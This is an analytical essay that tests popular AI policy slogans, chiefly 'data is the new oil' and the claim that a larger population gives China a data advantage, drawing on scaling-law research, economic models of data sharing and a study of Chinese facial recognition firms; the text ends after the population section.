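# How accurate have the popular slogans of AI policy turned out to be?

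## What a policy slogan claims and how to test it

Policymakers working on artificial intelligence (AI) often rely on short phrases about what drives the technology and who is ahead in it. "Data is the new oil" is one of the older ones. Neelie Kroes, then the European Commission's vice-president for digital policy, called data a 21st-century commodity and "the new oil" in a September 2012 video address to an open-data festival in Helsinki. The Open Knowledge Foundation's *Rest assured, the EU is behind you* (2012) contains the transcript. Kroes was arguing for a proposed law that would let businesses and citizens across the EU reuse public-sector information without complicated or costly conditions. She estimated that this could bring gains of around €40 billion a year.

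Five other phrases have a similar history. Two are that a country with a larger population has an advantage in data, and that compute (the computing power used to train or run AI systems, and the chips that provide it) is the bottleneck. The other three are that China cannot keep up without advanced chips, that more training compute means a more dangerous model, and that regulation means losing a race with China. All six are old enough to compare with events up to late 2026.

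A slogan, as used here, is a short phrase that stands in for an analysis in a policy debate. Its claim is the testable statement it compresses, with the conditions spelled out. "Data is the new oil" is neither true nor false until someone specifies how data resembles oil. Kroes (2011), in the speech *Data is the new gold*, came much closer to a claim when she said that the best way to get value from data "is to give it away". That can be checked, and she offered some evidence. When a Danish authority lowered its fees for data, she said, the number of users rose by ten thousand percent, and the extra tax revenue came to four times the lost fees.

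### Two views of rules of thumb

An official who acts on a slogan without going back to the analysis is using it as a rule of thumb, or heuristic. *Heuristic decision making* (Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier, 2011) defines heuristics as simple rules that ignore part of the information. Psychologists disagree about how much harm this does.

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) presents the better-known view of rules of thumb, which is that they are usually reasonable but lead to systematic, predictable errors. For example, people judge an object to be closer the more sharply they see it, so they overestimate distances in haze. In one experiment the paper describes, people read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers, and estimated how likely each person was to be an engineer. Some were told that the group included 70 engineers,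 and others that it included 30. By the rules of probability, the odds should have differed between the two conditions by a factor of more than five, but the answers hardly differed because people went by how much the sketch resembled their idea of an engineer. Slogans based on a resemblance, such as "data is like oil" or "AI development is like a race", can lead people to make the same mistake.

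Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, argue that this research gave heuristics an undeserved bad name. A baseball player can catch a high ball by fixing his gaze on it and adjusting his running speed so that the angle of his gaze stays constant. This brings him to where the ball comes down without his having to compute its path or account for wind, spin and air resistance. In comparisons with standard statistical methods, Gigerenzer and Brighton also found that a simple rule can predict better than a complex one if it suits the environment. They call the study of which rules suit which environments "ecological rationality".

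The two camps are closer than their dispute suggests. Tversky and Kahneman also thought heuristics were useful in general, and the gaze rule, as Gigerenzer and Brighton describe it, works only once the ball is high in the air. A slogan can likewise be short and still be right, but it becomes a problem when the conditions that made it right change, which in AI can happen within a year or two.

### What goes into an AI system

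Most of the six slogans concern one of three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Ben Buchanan named them the "AI triad" in *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* (2020), published by CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues describe data as the raw material, algorithms as the instructions for using it, and compute as the engine that carries them out. They add skilled people, without whom none of the three is any use. They also point out that chips are physical objects from a handful of suppliers, while data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and non-rival, meaning that one party can use them without leaving less for others. This difference matters a great deal to governments.

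A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, the developer feeds the model huge amounts of data while an algorithm adjusts the parameters. A language model's data is mostly text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model learns to predict the next token. Inference is the use of the finished model. Each answer takes little computing, but a popular model gives a great many answers, so it makes sense to distinguish training compute from inference compute.

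Engineers count training compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on a computer. A common approximation for a language model is six operations per parameter per token. Gopher, a language model DeepMind presented in 2021, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about $5.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP.

Researchers compare models' abilities using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, a benchmark that was commonly used for years, consists of multiple-choice questions from dozens of school, university and professional subjects. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the trained parameters, so that anyone can download and run it. The developer has no practical way to take it back.

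### The scaling law

Behind the slogans about compute and data stands an empirical regularity: language models get better in a predictable way as developers enlarge them and feed them more text. A formula that relates a model's error to its size, its data and its compute is a scaling law. The most widely used one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this to the results:

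$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

$L$ is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The term with $N$ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the term with $D$ is the extra loss from its limited training data. The researchers estimate the constants $A$, $B$, $a$ and $b$ from their training runs.

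The 2022 values that people still quote were inaccurate. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 usable data points from the position and color of the dots in a published chart and refitted the same formula.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) | Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| $A$ | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| $a$ | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
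| $B$ | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| $b$ | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

The 2022 team later confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early. The paper had also rounded the results. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that margins of error as narrow as the paper's would have required about 600,000 training runs.

With the newer constants, the formula attributes about 0.05 of Gopher's loss to its limited size and about 0.13 to its limited training text, which means DeepMind had built a model too large for its training data. Hoffmann and colleagues had reached the same conclusion and tested it with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute as Gopher. For Chinchilla, the two terms are nearly equal, at about 0.08 each. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than 7 points above Gopher, although the formula puts their total losses only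 about 0.03 apart (1.97 against 2.00). The law predicts loss, but it doesn't predict how much a given drop in loss will improve a model's abilities.

The formula also implies diminishing returns. Using the exponents from *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), ten times the compute, well divided between model size and data, removes about a third of the loss above $E$, and the next tenfold increase removes about a third of what is left. The paper's constants are almost the same as those in the 2024 revision, though the paper found that the formula fit relatively poorly compared with more flexible statistical methods.

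The 2022 formula forecasts well within the range of the experiments. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, traced errors of up to several percent to the formula's assumption that model size and data act independently. The errors were worst for models trained on far too much or far too little text for their size. Raising the sum of the formula's two terms to a further power corrects most of the error. At the compute of frontier models, the revised formula and the 2022 one differ a hundredfold on the best ratio of tokens to parameters. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for other constants that fitted each set at least as well as those from the standard method. Extrapolated to 300 times the largest training run, these fits gave estimates of the compute needed for a given loss that differed by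 a factor of between 14 and 146. It is about as well established as anything in the field that more compute lowers the loss, but slogans tend to blur this with the much less certain question of how much compute a distant level of loss will take.

### The test and the four verdicts

Engineers have drawn a rule of thumb from this work, which is to train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter. The rule is a good trial case for the test because it is as short as a slogan and the evidence on it is unusually clear.

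The first step is to state the phrase's full claim, which is that about 20 training tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. The second is to establish when and where that was true. The ratio fitted the experiments of 2022, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that it is optimal only for minimizing training loss at a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use has reason to train a smaller model on more text, since a smaller model is cheaper to run. The third step is to check the later evidence. The constants published in 2022 actually implied about 70 tokens per parameter, and the corrected ones brought the figure back to about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found the advice robust, while the Meta study gives reason to doubt it at the largest scales. The fourth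 step is to look for decisions that relied on the phrase. Developers commonly keep one ratio as they scale up, so an error in the rule would carry into their most expensive training runs. The last step is to write a more accurate version, short if possible, such as "about 20 tokens per parameter, if you care only about the cost of training, and check again at larger scales".

The outcome is one of four verdicts.

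- Held: the claim was right when policymakers took it up, and the evidence up to late 2026 still supports it without important exceptions.
- Held under conditions: the claim is right in some circumstances and not in others, and the slogan leaves the circumstances out. The rule of 20 tokens belongs here.
- Outdated: the claim was right, or a fair reading of the evidence, when it came into use, and later events have removed its support.
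- Wrong: the evidence did not support the claim even at the time, in the cases that mattered for policy.

The boundaries between verdicts are not sharp. A condition that used to hold almost everywhere may now hold almost nowhere, in which case "outdated" is more accurate. The verdict also depends heavily on how the slogan is spelled out, since nearly any slogan has a reading, such as "data is valuable," that is too weak for anyone to dispute. The test should use the reading needed to justify the policy decision. The verdict applies to the claim rather than the person who made it, so an official in 2012 could have been reasonable and still turned out to be mistaken.

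### How a true claim can mislead

In February 2019 the Indian government published a draft e-commerce policy that proposed restricting the flow of data out of the country. The draft called "data is the new oil" almost a cliché, according to ThePrint's *Govt proposes conditions for data storage abroad in draft e-commerce policy*. Kroes had used the same slogan to support a law that made data freer to use.

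Both governments could be right that data is valuable, but they disagreed over a further premise. For Kroes, data was worth more the more people reused it. In the Indian draft, whoever processes the data "can appropriate all the value", so a country that lets its data go abroad loses the benefit. The two proposals do not flatly contradict each other, because Kroes's covered public records and the Indian draft covered mostly the data of consumers and online platforms. But each relied on a way in which data is unlike oil. Giving data away makes sense because use does not exhaust it, and the Indian draft itself remarks that data, unlike oil, flows freely across borders. The comparison with oil added little beyond the idea that data is worth having. The policies came from premises the slogan leaves unstated, and those premises are what need to be checked.

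A more recent case is the White House's executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025). It describes the United States as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI and concludes that American companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win. It therefore sets up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Even if the race is real, the conclusion depends on two more premises, that state laws slow the companies down and that they do so enough to change who leads. The order supports the first by arguing that up to 50 different sets of rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, but it gives no estimate for the second.

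## The claim that data is the new oil

Most accounts trace the phrase "data is the new oil" to Clive Humby, a British mathematician who had designed the customer club of the supermarket Tesco. He used it as the title of a speech to American advertisers in 2006, according to *Data as a commodity*, a page from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. Humby's point, as Farronato (2025) summarizes it in *Data as the New Oil*, was that data, like crude oil, has value only in combination with technologies that refine it into something useful. People often explain this by quoting a passage that begins "Data is just like crude". Many later writers credit the passage to Humby, but it comes from a blog post that Michael Palmer wrote in November 2006.

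The comparison is a good one in that both oil and data became more valuable as people found new uses for them. Edwin Drake drilled his first well in Pennsylvania in 1859, but it soon shut down because crude oil, then useful mainly as lamp fuel, sold for too little. Oil became valuable over the following decades as engineers learned to turn it into gasoline and plastics. Farronato sees the same pattern in data, from Google's ranking of web pages and Amazon's product suggestions to today's generative AI.

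### From refining to hoarding

The meaning of "data is the new oil" changed as the phrase spread. In *A Three-Fold Logical Critique*, a Marxist attack on the comparison, Wang (2026) distinguishes three stages: data as something to refine, data as a natural resource, and data as a source of monopoly power. By 2011 the World Economic Forum was calling personal data the new "oil" and a valuable resource of the 21st century. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, later told an audience in Houston that data was the new oil and the new gold.

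The slogan became an argument about monopoly with The Economist's editorial *The world's most valuable resource is no longer oil, but data* (2017). It compared Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft, which had together made over $25 billion in net profit in one quarter, with the oil giants of a century earlier. It called for new antitrust rules but didn't support breaking up the companies as the US government had broken up Standard Oil. That summer, the BBC's *Data is not the new oil* took the magazine's attention to the phrase as a sign that it had become fashionable in policy circles.

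Wang regards this development as ideology, a way for large companies to treat other people's data as if it belonged to nobody. A less sinister explanation is that "oil" suggests both a raw material and a source of riches, and the second idea is easier to remember. Nolin (2019), in *Data as oil, infrastructure or asset?*, found that the oil metaphor conveys that owning data can bring great wealth. If data is infrastructure instead, it has no intrinsic value and the profits belong to whoever processes it. Humby's original point is closer to the infrastructure view. India's draft e-commerce policy mixed the two views by crediting the processor with the value while still aiming to keep the data in India.

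Thinking of data as a stock also makes it natural to rank countries by how much they hold, as the investor Kai-Fu Lee did when he called China the Saudi Arabia of data.

### Oil and data compared

| Property | Oil | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | One user's barrel is not available to another | Any number of users can work with the same data at once |
| Depletion | Use exhausts a deposit | Use leaves the data intact |
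| Cost of copying | Nobody can copy a barrel | Close to nothing |
| Ageing | Keeps for millions of years underground | Varies: a date of birth lasts, a record of last week's searches soon loses its value |
| Interchangeability | Barrels of the same grade are substitutes | Most datasets suit particular purposes |
| Value of an additional unit | About the same as the last one, at a given price | Falls for more of the same, but can rise when different data are combined |

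The difference critics mention most is that data, unlike burned oil, can be used again. The World Economic Forum's *You may have heard data is the new oil. It's not* (2018) gives the example of a clinical trial of heart drugs. Researchers went back to the trial's data and found that the medicine could also be used to destroy a protein associated with nearly half of all cancers.

Data is also less interchangeable than oil, a difference that gets less attention but matters at least as much for policy. Evans points out in *There's no such thing as data* that Siemens has telemetry from wind turbines and London's transport authority has records of ticket swipes, but nobody can plan a bus route with the turbine data. A country's total volume of data is therefore not very meaningful. Evans also says that data "isn't worth anything", which is too strong, since companies pay for some of it.

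Data differs from oil most in the value of an additional unit, which tends to fall as data accumulates. One study of Amazon's sales forecasts found that forecasts for a product improved with the square root of the number of weeks of data on it, while adding more products in the same category hardly helped. Language models also show diminishing returns. Under the corrected scaling law from the previous section, doubling the training text removes only about 22% of the error that comes from having too little text.

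Combining datasets can have the opposite effect. At a US Army symposium covered by C4ISRNET, the retired general John Ferrari compared data with ice rather than oil, because a single cube melts quickly on a summer day but several bags packed around a keg stay cold. He complained that the Pentagon kept its datasets apart, partly for fear that merging unclassified data would make it classified.

These properties also make data hard to price. Buyers can't judge what a piece of information is worth until they know it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it, a problem economists call Arrow's information paradox. Farronato adds that generative AI learns from many small sources at once, so it is hard to work out how much each one contributed.

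### Why companies keep data to themselves

If many users can share data at no loss to anyone, the economic danger is underuse. The fullest version of this argument is by the economists Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, a working paper that the *American Economic Review* published in 2020. Their simple model has $N$ firms, such as makers of self-driving cars. Firm $i$ produces output $Y_i$ from labor $L_i$ and data $D_i$:

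$$Y_i = D_i^{\eta} L_i$$

The parameter $\eta$ measures how important data is. Every unit sold, such as a mile driven, produces one piece of data, so that

$$D_i = \left[\alpha x + (1-\alpha)\tilde{x}N\right]Y_i$$

Here $x$ is the share of its own data that a firm may use, $\tilde{x}$ is the share of the other firms' data it may use, and $\alpha$ is the weight of its own data relative to theirs. Putting the second equation into the first gives

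$$Y_i = \left(\left[\alpha x + (1-\alpha)\tilde{x}N\right]^{\eta} L_i\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\eta}}$$

As a made-up example, suppose there are 100 firms, $\alpha$ is one half, $\eta$ is 0.05 and each firm uses all of its own data. The square bracket equals 0.5 if the firms share nothing and 50.5 if they share everything. Sharing everything therefore lets each firm produce about 27% more with the same number of workers, even though data matters only a little in this example. Reallocating a fixed quantity of oil could not have that effect, because any barrel one firm gains must come from another.

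In the model, though, firms may hoard data even when society would gain from wider use, because selling it to competitors makes it more likely that one of them will replace the seller. Jones and Tonetti give the example of software that diagnoses skin cancer. Each hospital could train such software on images of its own patients, but if hospitals shared their images, every competing program could learn from those of all patients in the country. A single hospital may gain too little from selling its images to be willing to do so.

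The paper compares several ways of assigning rights to data. When firms own the data, they tend to use too much of their own customers' information, which reduces privacy, and to sell too little to others. Sharp government limits on data use protect privacy but may do even more harm than firms' hoarding does. When consumers own their data, they weigh their privacy against the money they could earn from selling it, and they sell to many firms. For a broad range of assumptions, the outcome is close to the best possible.

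That last result is less secure than the general point about underuse. It relies on the assumption that consumers cannot commit to selling their data to only one firm. If a dominant firm could buy exclusive rights from everyone, consumer ownership might lead to hoarding too. Jones and Tonetti defend the assumption by pointing to the many companies that have broken their own promises about data. They also leave out some harms, such as firms using data to charge certain customers more.

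The oil comparison has some support, since owners of valuable data restrict access to it. But unlike a company that sells oil, a company that sells data keeps all of it and loses only its exclusivity.

### Is the text running out?

Language models need so much text that researchers began to ask whether the supply would last. The best-known estimate comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), which the research group Epoch AI revised in 2024. The revised version multiplies the roughly 250 billion web pages in Google's index by the average amount of text on a page, which gives a stock of around 510 trillion tokens. It then subtracts low-quality text, assuming that 10% to 40% of web text is good enough after duplicates are removed, and adjusts upward because developers can train on the same text several times, with diminishing returns. Epoch AI's resulting estimate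 is about 300 trillion usable tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The largest training datasets in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that pace, a developer would need the entire stock of text in a little under four years. Epoch AI gave an 80% chance that this would happen between 2026 and 2032. It would happen sooner if developers trained small models on extra text to make them cheap to run. In the most extreme case considered, this could have exhausted the stock by 2025.

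The first version of the forecast predicted that high-quality text would be fully used by 2024. It was wrong because it underestimated the supply. Later experiments found that carefully filtered web text can be better than curated collections such as books and papers. That finding multiplied the estimated stock by five, and evidence that repeating text does little harm multiplied it by another two to five. Oil reserves have grown in much the same way, as better drilling made more oil worth extracting.

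By late 2026 developers had responded to the shortage of good text mainly by generating synthetic data, which is text that an AI model produces for training other models. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens, taken from a mixture for which a data company had generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens. Most of the models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), an open-source family released in November, were trained on 22 trillion tokens, about 10 trillion of them synthetic. At Epoch's growth rate, the largest datasets of 2026 would have contained nearly 60 trillion tokens. The leading companies don't publish their figures, so these open models are not enough to establish whether the trend has slowed at the frontier, but they do show that a developer can build a large modern model with far less than 300 trillion tokens of human text.

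Most of this synthetic text is reworked human text. About 6.5 trillion of Arcee's synthetic tokens came from rephrasing web pages, and the K2-Horizon team based much of theirs on documents retrieved from a large web collection. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) concludes that synthetic text has to stay grounded in its sources. The K2-Horizon team found that mathematical and instruction-style data helped small models quickly but then stopped helping, while ordinary web text was more useful to larger ones.

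*It's All Training* (2026) gives the clearest example of how far data can be refined. It expanded about 80 million tokens of source text, drawn from 58,698 Wikipedia articles plus some recipes and other documents, into almost 80 billion tokens of synthetic text. It then compared three otherwise identical models of 600 million parameters, one trained on the synthetic text and two on different collections of human-written text. The synthetic-text model scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests, even after the other two had received extra training in answering questions. However, it did worse than comparable published models on tests of broad web knowledge. The method also relied on examples from a frontier model, which had learned from enormous amounts of text, so the result doesn't prove that 58,698 articles are enough to build an AI system from nothing.

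Reinforcement learning further eased the data constraint. A model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a checker scores the attempts, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. The developer needs tasks and a way to check answers, but no human-written solutions. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) judges that AI progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more good web text, but that reinforcement learning and other new techniques kept the overall pace up.

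Text also "runs out" in a different sense from oil. Fortune (2024) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, one of the Epoch authors, compared the demand for text to a gold rush that depletes a finite resource, but a developer that has trained on the whole public web leaves it there for every other developer. An oil shortage gives whoever still has oil power over the rest, whereas a shortage of new public text affects all developers in a similar way. The advantage goes to those with private data or better methods of producing more data.

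### What AI companies pay for

Epoch observed in 2024 that the leading laboratories spent far more on compute than on data, and expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. When companies do pay for data, they rarely buy it in bulk.

Some payments for data are for permission to use it. When the discussion site Reddit prepared to sell shares in 2024, it disclosed data-licensing contracts worth $203 million over two to three years. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. Anthropic already had the text, which had cost almost nothing to copy, so the expense was a legal one. These prices reflect legal rights and the ability to block access at least as much as how useful the text is.

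Other payments are for skilled work. Forethought describes how data-labelling companies such as Scale AI have moved from casual workers to qualified specialists. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as examples for its systems. Startups such as Mechanize build training environments, which are simulated workplaces or software projects where a model practices and receives a score. This data did not exist until someone paid for it, so a stockpile would not have contained it.

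*Why Data Is Not the New Oil* (2019), published on the law and economics blog *Truth on the Market*, made a similar argument before the current boom. It attributed the value of technology companies to a combination of skilled labor, heavy investment and advanced technology, with data as one of several ingredients. Recent spending fits this argument well, and also fits the part of Wang's critique that says people make data through their work and that talk of "mining" conceals this.

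### Markets for data

If data were like oil, people should be able to trade it the same way, and China has gone furthest in trying. According to the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's *Taking the Wrong Lesson from China's AI Strategy*, Chinese officials announced incentives in 2015 to treat data as a key "factor of production", the economists' term for basic inputs such as land, labor and capital. China later became the first country to create official data markets, and it developed standards that let companies list data as an asset on their balance sheets.

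Opening a data exchange is easier than getting companies to trade on it, and companies can record data as an asset on their balance sheets without selling it. The properties in the table give reasons to expect trading to be difficult. An oil exchange can quote one price for a standard grade, but datasets differ in purpose, quality and age. Buyers can't fully inspect them in advance and could copy them afterward. The seller may also prefer to keep its data exclusive rather than sell it for a modest fee, as in Jones and Tonetti's model.

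Data does trade successfully in some narrower settings. Companies have long licensed maps, and credit bureaus collect borrowers' records from many lenders and sell reports back to them. In both cases, buyers know what the product is for, and the seller can supply many customers at once. These markets sell access to data, which the economist Hal Varian concluded in 2018 may matter more than ownership.

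### Policies that relied on the slogan

Treating data as a national stock supports policies that keep it inside the country, as the Indian draft proposed. Privacy or security may be good reasons for such a policy, but the comparison with oil leaves out its drawbacks as industrial policy. Keeping data at home does not make domestic companies better at using it, and it prevents combining that data with data from elsewhere.

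The Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub criticizes the Trump administration for imitating China by building a unified federal dataset, putting privacy, security and democratic accountability at risk. Combining data has real benefits, but it is also dangerous because merged records reveal more about each person than separate ones do. Farronato compares the loss of privacy to the pollution from oil, since in both cases much of the harm falls on people who do not share in the profits.

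The slogan was more useful in competition policy, where it drew attention to companies that controlled access to something their rivals needed. That concern is reasonable, and Jones and Tonetti's model supports it. The comparison with Standard Oil suggests breaking up such companies, but because data is non-rival, a regulator can instead order a company to share its data with competitors without taking any of it away.

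American officials have begun to compare oil with computing power instead of data. In December 2025 Jacob Helberg, a senior US economic official, said that the 20th century ran on oil and steel and that the 21st "runs on compute and the minerals that feed it". *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) quotes his statement at the start. The comparison suits chips better than data, because chips, like oil, are rival goods that nobody can simply copy.

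Humby's claim that data needs processing before it is worth much has held up. The policies were based on a different claim, that a country or company gains a lasting advantage in AI by accumulating data and keeping it from others. That claim is generally wrong, and holds only for particular data that others need and cannot obtain or recreate. It was also wrong in 2017, when economists already understood that data is non-rival, meaning that sharing it doesn't use it up.

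## The claim that a larger population gives a data advantage

Kai-Fu Lee's comparison of China with Saudi Arabia summed up part of his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, which many people in Washington read. Lee had headed Google's business in China before he became a venture capitalist in Beijing. He knew the American and Chinese technology industries well, though he had a financial interest in China's. Policymakers took from him the claim that a country with more people will build better AI because its companies have more data to learn from.

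### Lee's argument

Lee thought AI research had produced only one great breakthrough, deep learning, about ten years earlier. In deep learning, a neural network learns a task from a very large number of examples. He expected the following years to consist mostly of applying it. *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World* (Pressman and Chandler, 2018) summarizes this as a shift from an "Age of Discovery", which favored brilliant researchers, to an "Age of Implementation", in which competent engineers would be enough. If everyone has the same method and good enough engineers, the company with the most examples gets the best product.

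Lee argued that China would have the most examples because it had more users and recorded more about each of them. In a New York talk, transcribed as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, he estimated that a Chinese company would have three to four times as many users as a similar American one and three to four times as much data on each user, or roughly 10 times the data overall. The data on each user came from phones, since people in China used them to pay in shops, rent bicycles, order meals and even pay taxes. Lee told CBS News that China had 10 times as many takeout orders as the United States, 50 times as many mobile payments and 300 times as many shared-bicycle rides.

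In the McKinsey Global Institute interview *Kai-Fu Lee’s perspectives on two global leaders in artificial intelligence*, Lee said that most Chinese users were willing to give up some privacy for convenience, which made their data easier to collect. From all this he concluded that a company would improve its AI more by getting more data than by hiring "three brilliant scientists". By that reasoning, America's clearest advantage, its researchers, was no longer important.

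In September 2018, Lee also told a forum in China that the country would be on an equal footing with the United States in AI technology within five years (Gao and Wu, 2018, *China Is to Data What Saudi Arabia Is to Oil*). At New York University, he said that China could pull ahead in business AI in as few as two years (NYU Tandon, *Why China could win the ‘AI superpowers’ war against the US*).

Lee's own version had conditions that the slogan leaves out. He told the New York audience that his assumption that there would be no second breakthrough "may very well be wrong", and that the United States would probably lead if one came. He also assessed four kinds of AI separately. For internet services, he thought the United States was ahead but China was catching up. For AI in banks, hospitals and other businesses, he thought the United States led by five years or more, because most Chinese organizations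 had not yet digitized and organized their records. He expected China to lead in perception, meaning AI that works with cameras and sensors, and he put the odds for robots and self-driving vehicles at 50-50.

### Five dimensions of data

The most useful early reply was *Much Ado About Data* (2019) by Matt Sheehan, a researcher at MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank in Chicago. Sheehan compared data with labor. China has many workers, but its economy also depends on their skills and on whether they can move to where employers need them. He divided data into five dimensions and judged which country was ahead in each. The South China Morning Post's *Think China's data is an unbeatable AI advantage?* reported that the two countries tied on quantity and each led in two of the other dimensions.

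| Dimension | Meaning | Ahead in 2019 | Sheehan's main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | How many users the data covers | Neither | China has more users at home, but American companies have more abroad |
| Depth | How much of each user's behavior the data captures | China | Phones record payments, meals and journeys as well as online activity |
| Quality | How accurate and well organized the data is | United States | American hospitals, companies and agencies digitized their records earlier |
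| Diversity | How varied the users and situations are | United States | American platforms have users of many languages and ethnicities |
| Access | Whether companies and agencies can obtain the data | China, for public spaces | City governments share camera and traffic data with private firms |

The tie on quantity bears most directly on population. WeChat, the messaging and payment app that nearly everyone in China uses, had 1.1 billion users in 2019, few of them abroad. Facebook had 2.3 billion, most of them outside the United States. A large home market helped WeChat grow quickly, but Facebook still reached more people.

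Sheehan called his scores a relatively subjective snapshot. He didn't say how much each dimension should count, so the scores don't show who was ahead overall. The right weights depend on the product, since a shopping app needs depth and a translation program needs diversity. Andrew Ng, a former chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, told Fortune (2021) that the huge datasets of consumer internet companies don't help much with finding defective parts on a production line or understanding medical records.

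*Messier than Oil* (2020), a report from CSET, applied the same reasoning to military AI. Comparisons of how much raw data each country produces were common then. Axios (2019), for example, called China's data "an enormous asset" because it was growing 3% faster than the world average. CSET proposed asking instead which country first has digitally stored, clean, labelled data that is ready for training an algorithm for a particular application. It also found little reason to expect that commercial data would give China an advantage on the battlefield, because military systems need data from the environments where they will operate.

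Even so, people kept making the claim. A commentary from CNAS (2021), a Washington security think tank, argued that China could hobble its economic rivals just by withholding the data of its 1.4 billion people.

### Whether China had looser privacy

Lee's point about privacy had the most immediate effect on policy, because it gave American companies an argument against regulation. Mark Zuckerberg told Congress in 2018 that restricting Facebook's use of personal data would make the United States fall behind Chinese companies. Sacks and Laskai, who recount his testimony, replied that China was already building its own data protection rules. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, later called the data advantage a "myth" that bolstered arguments against an American privacy law.

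Chinese users may also have cared more about privacy than Lee suggested. Jeffrey Ding, then at Oxford, said in *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2019) that Western observers confused privacy from the government with privacy from companies. Chinese consumers could do little about the former, but they worried about companies that were careless with their data. Lee had said in New York that Chinese consumers were beginning to ask for privacy and that selling personal data was already a crime.

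For companies, later events have mostly supported Sacks and Ding. The legal scholar Jia (2024) reports in *Authoritarian Privacy* that China has since enacted and enforced several privacy laws. According to the Atlantic Council (2026), a company that builds medical AI there must now show that it obtained its training data lawfully and with consent, and it faces further rules on moving that data abroad. But Cory (2026), in *Nigel Cory Testimony*, told a US congressional commission that China combines the world's most elaborate legal structure for governing data with the least constrained state access to it. Any advantage from weak privacy therefore probably lies where the government collects the data and lets companies use it.

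### The best evidence in favor

Facial recognition is such a case. Chinese police forces hire private companies to analyze video from street cameras. The companies need access to the video to do the work, and they can use what their algorithms learn from it to build products for other customers, such as a system that tracks shoppers through a store. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, the economists Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) studied whether companies that got more of this data went on to release more commercial software.

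The economists identified 7,837 Chinese facial recognition firms, then searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 public security contracts that involved at least one of the firms. They couldn't observe how much data each contract provided, so they estimated it from the number of modern surveillance cameras per resident in the prefecture, the administrative level below a province. They classed a contract as data-rich if the prefecture was above the median when the police awarded the contract, and as data-scarce if below.

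Simply comparing firms with and without police contracts would be misleading, because better firms win more contracts, and a contract also brings money and political connections. The study therefore used a triple-differences design. It compared each firm before and after its first police contract, compared this change across firms that received contracts at different times, and then compared data-rich contracts with data-scarce ones. The equation is

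$$y_{it} = \sum_T \beta_{1T}\,T_{it}\,\mathrm{Data}_i + \sum_T \beta_{2T}\,T_{it} + \alpha_t + \gamma_i + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is the total number of commercial software products firm $i$ has released by half-year $t$. The variables $T_{it}$ indicate the number of half-years before or after the firm's first contract, and $\mathrm{Data}_i$ equals 1 if that contract was data-rich and 0 otherwise. The terms $\alpha_t$ and $\gamma_i$ remove anything that affected all firms in the same period and any permanent differences between firms, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the error. The coefficients $\beta_{2T}$ measure how a firm's product total changes around a data-scarce contract, and $\beta_{1T}$ measure the additional effect of a data-rich one.

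Three years after a data-scarce contract, a firm had released about 5.8 more commercial products than just before it, allowing for trends common to all firms. A data-rich contract added another 1.9, or 20.2% of the level before the contract. It also added 2.9 products for government customers, an increase of 51.9%, so the firms did not neglect either market to serve the other. Firms with the two kinds of contract had followed similar paths beforehand. The result changed little when the economists allowed for the size of the contract and the wealth of the prefecture, or left out Beijing and Shanghai, where political connections might matter most.

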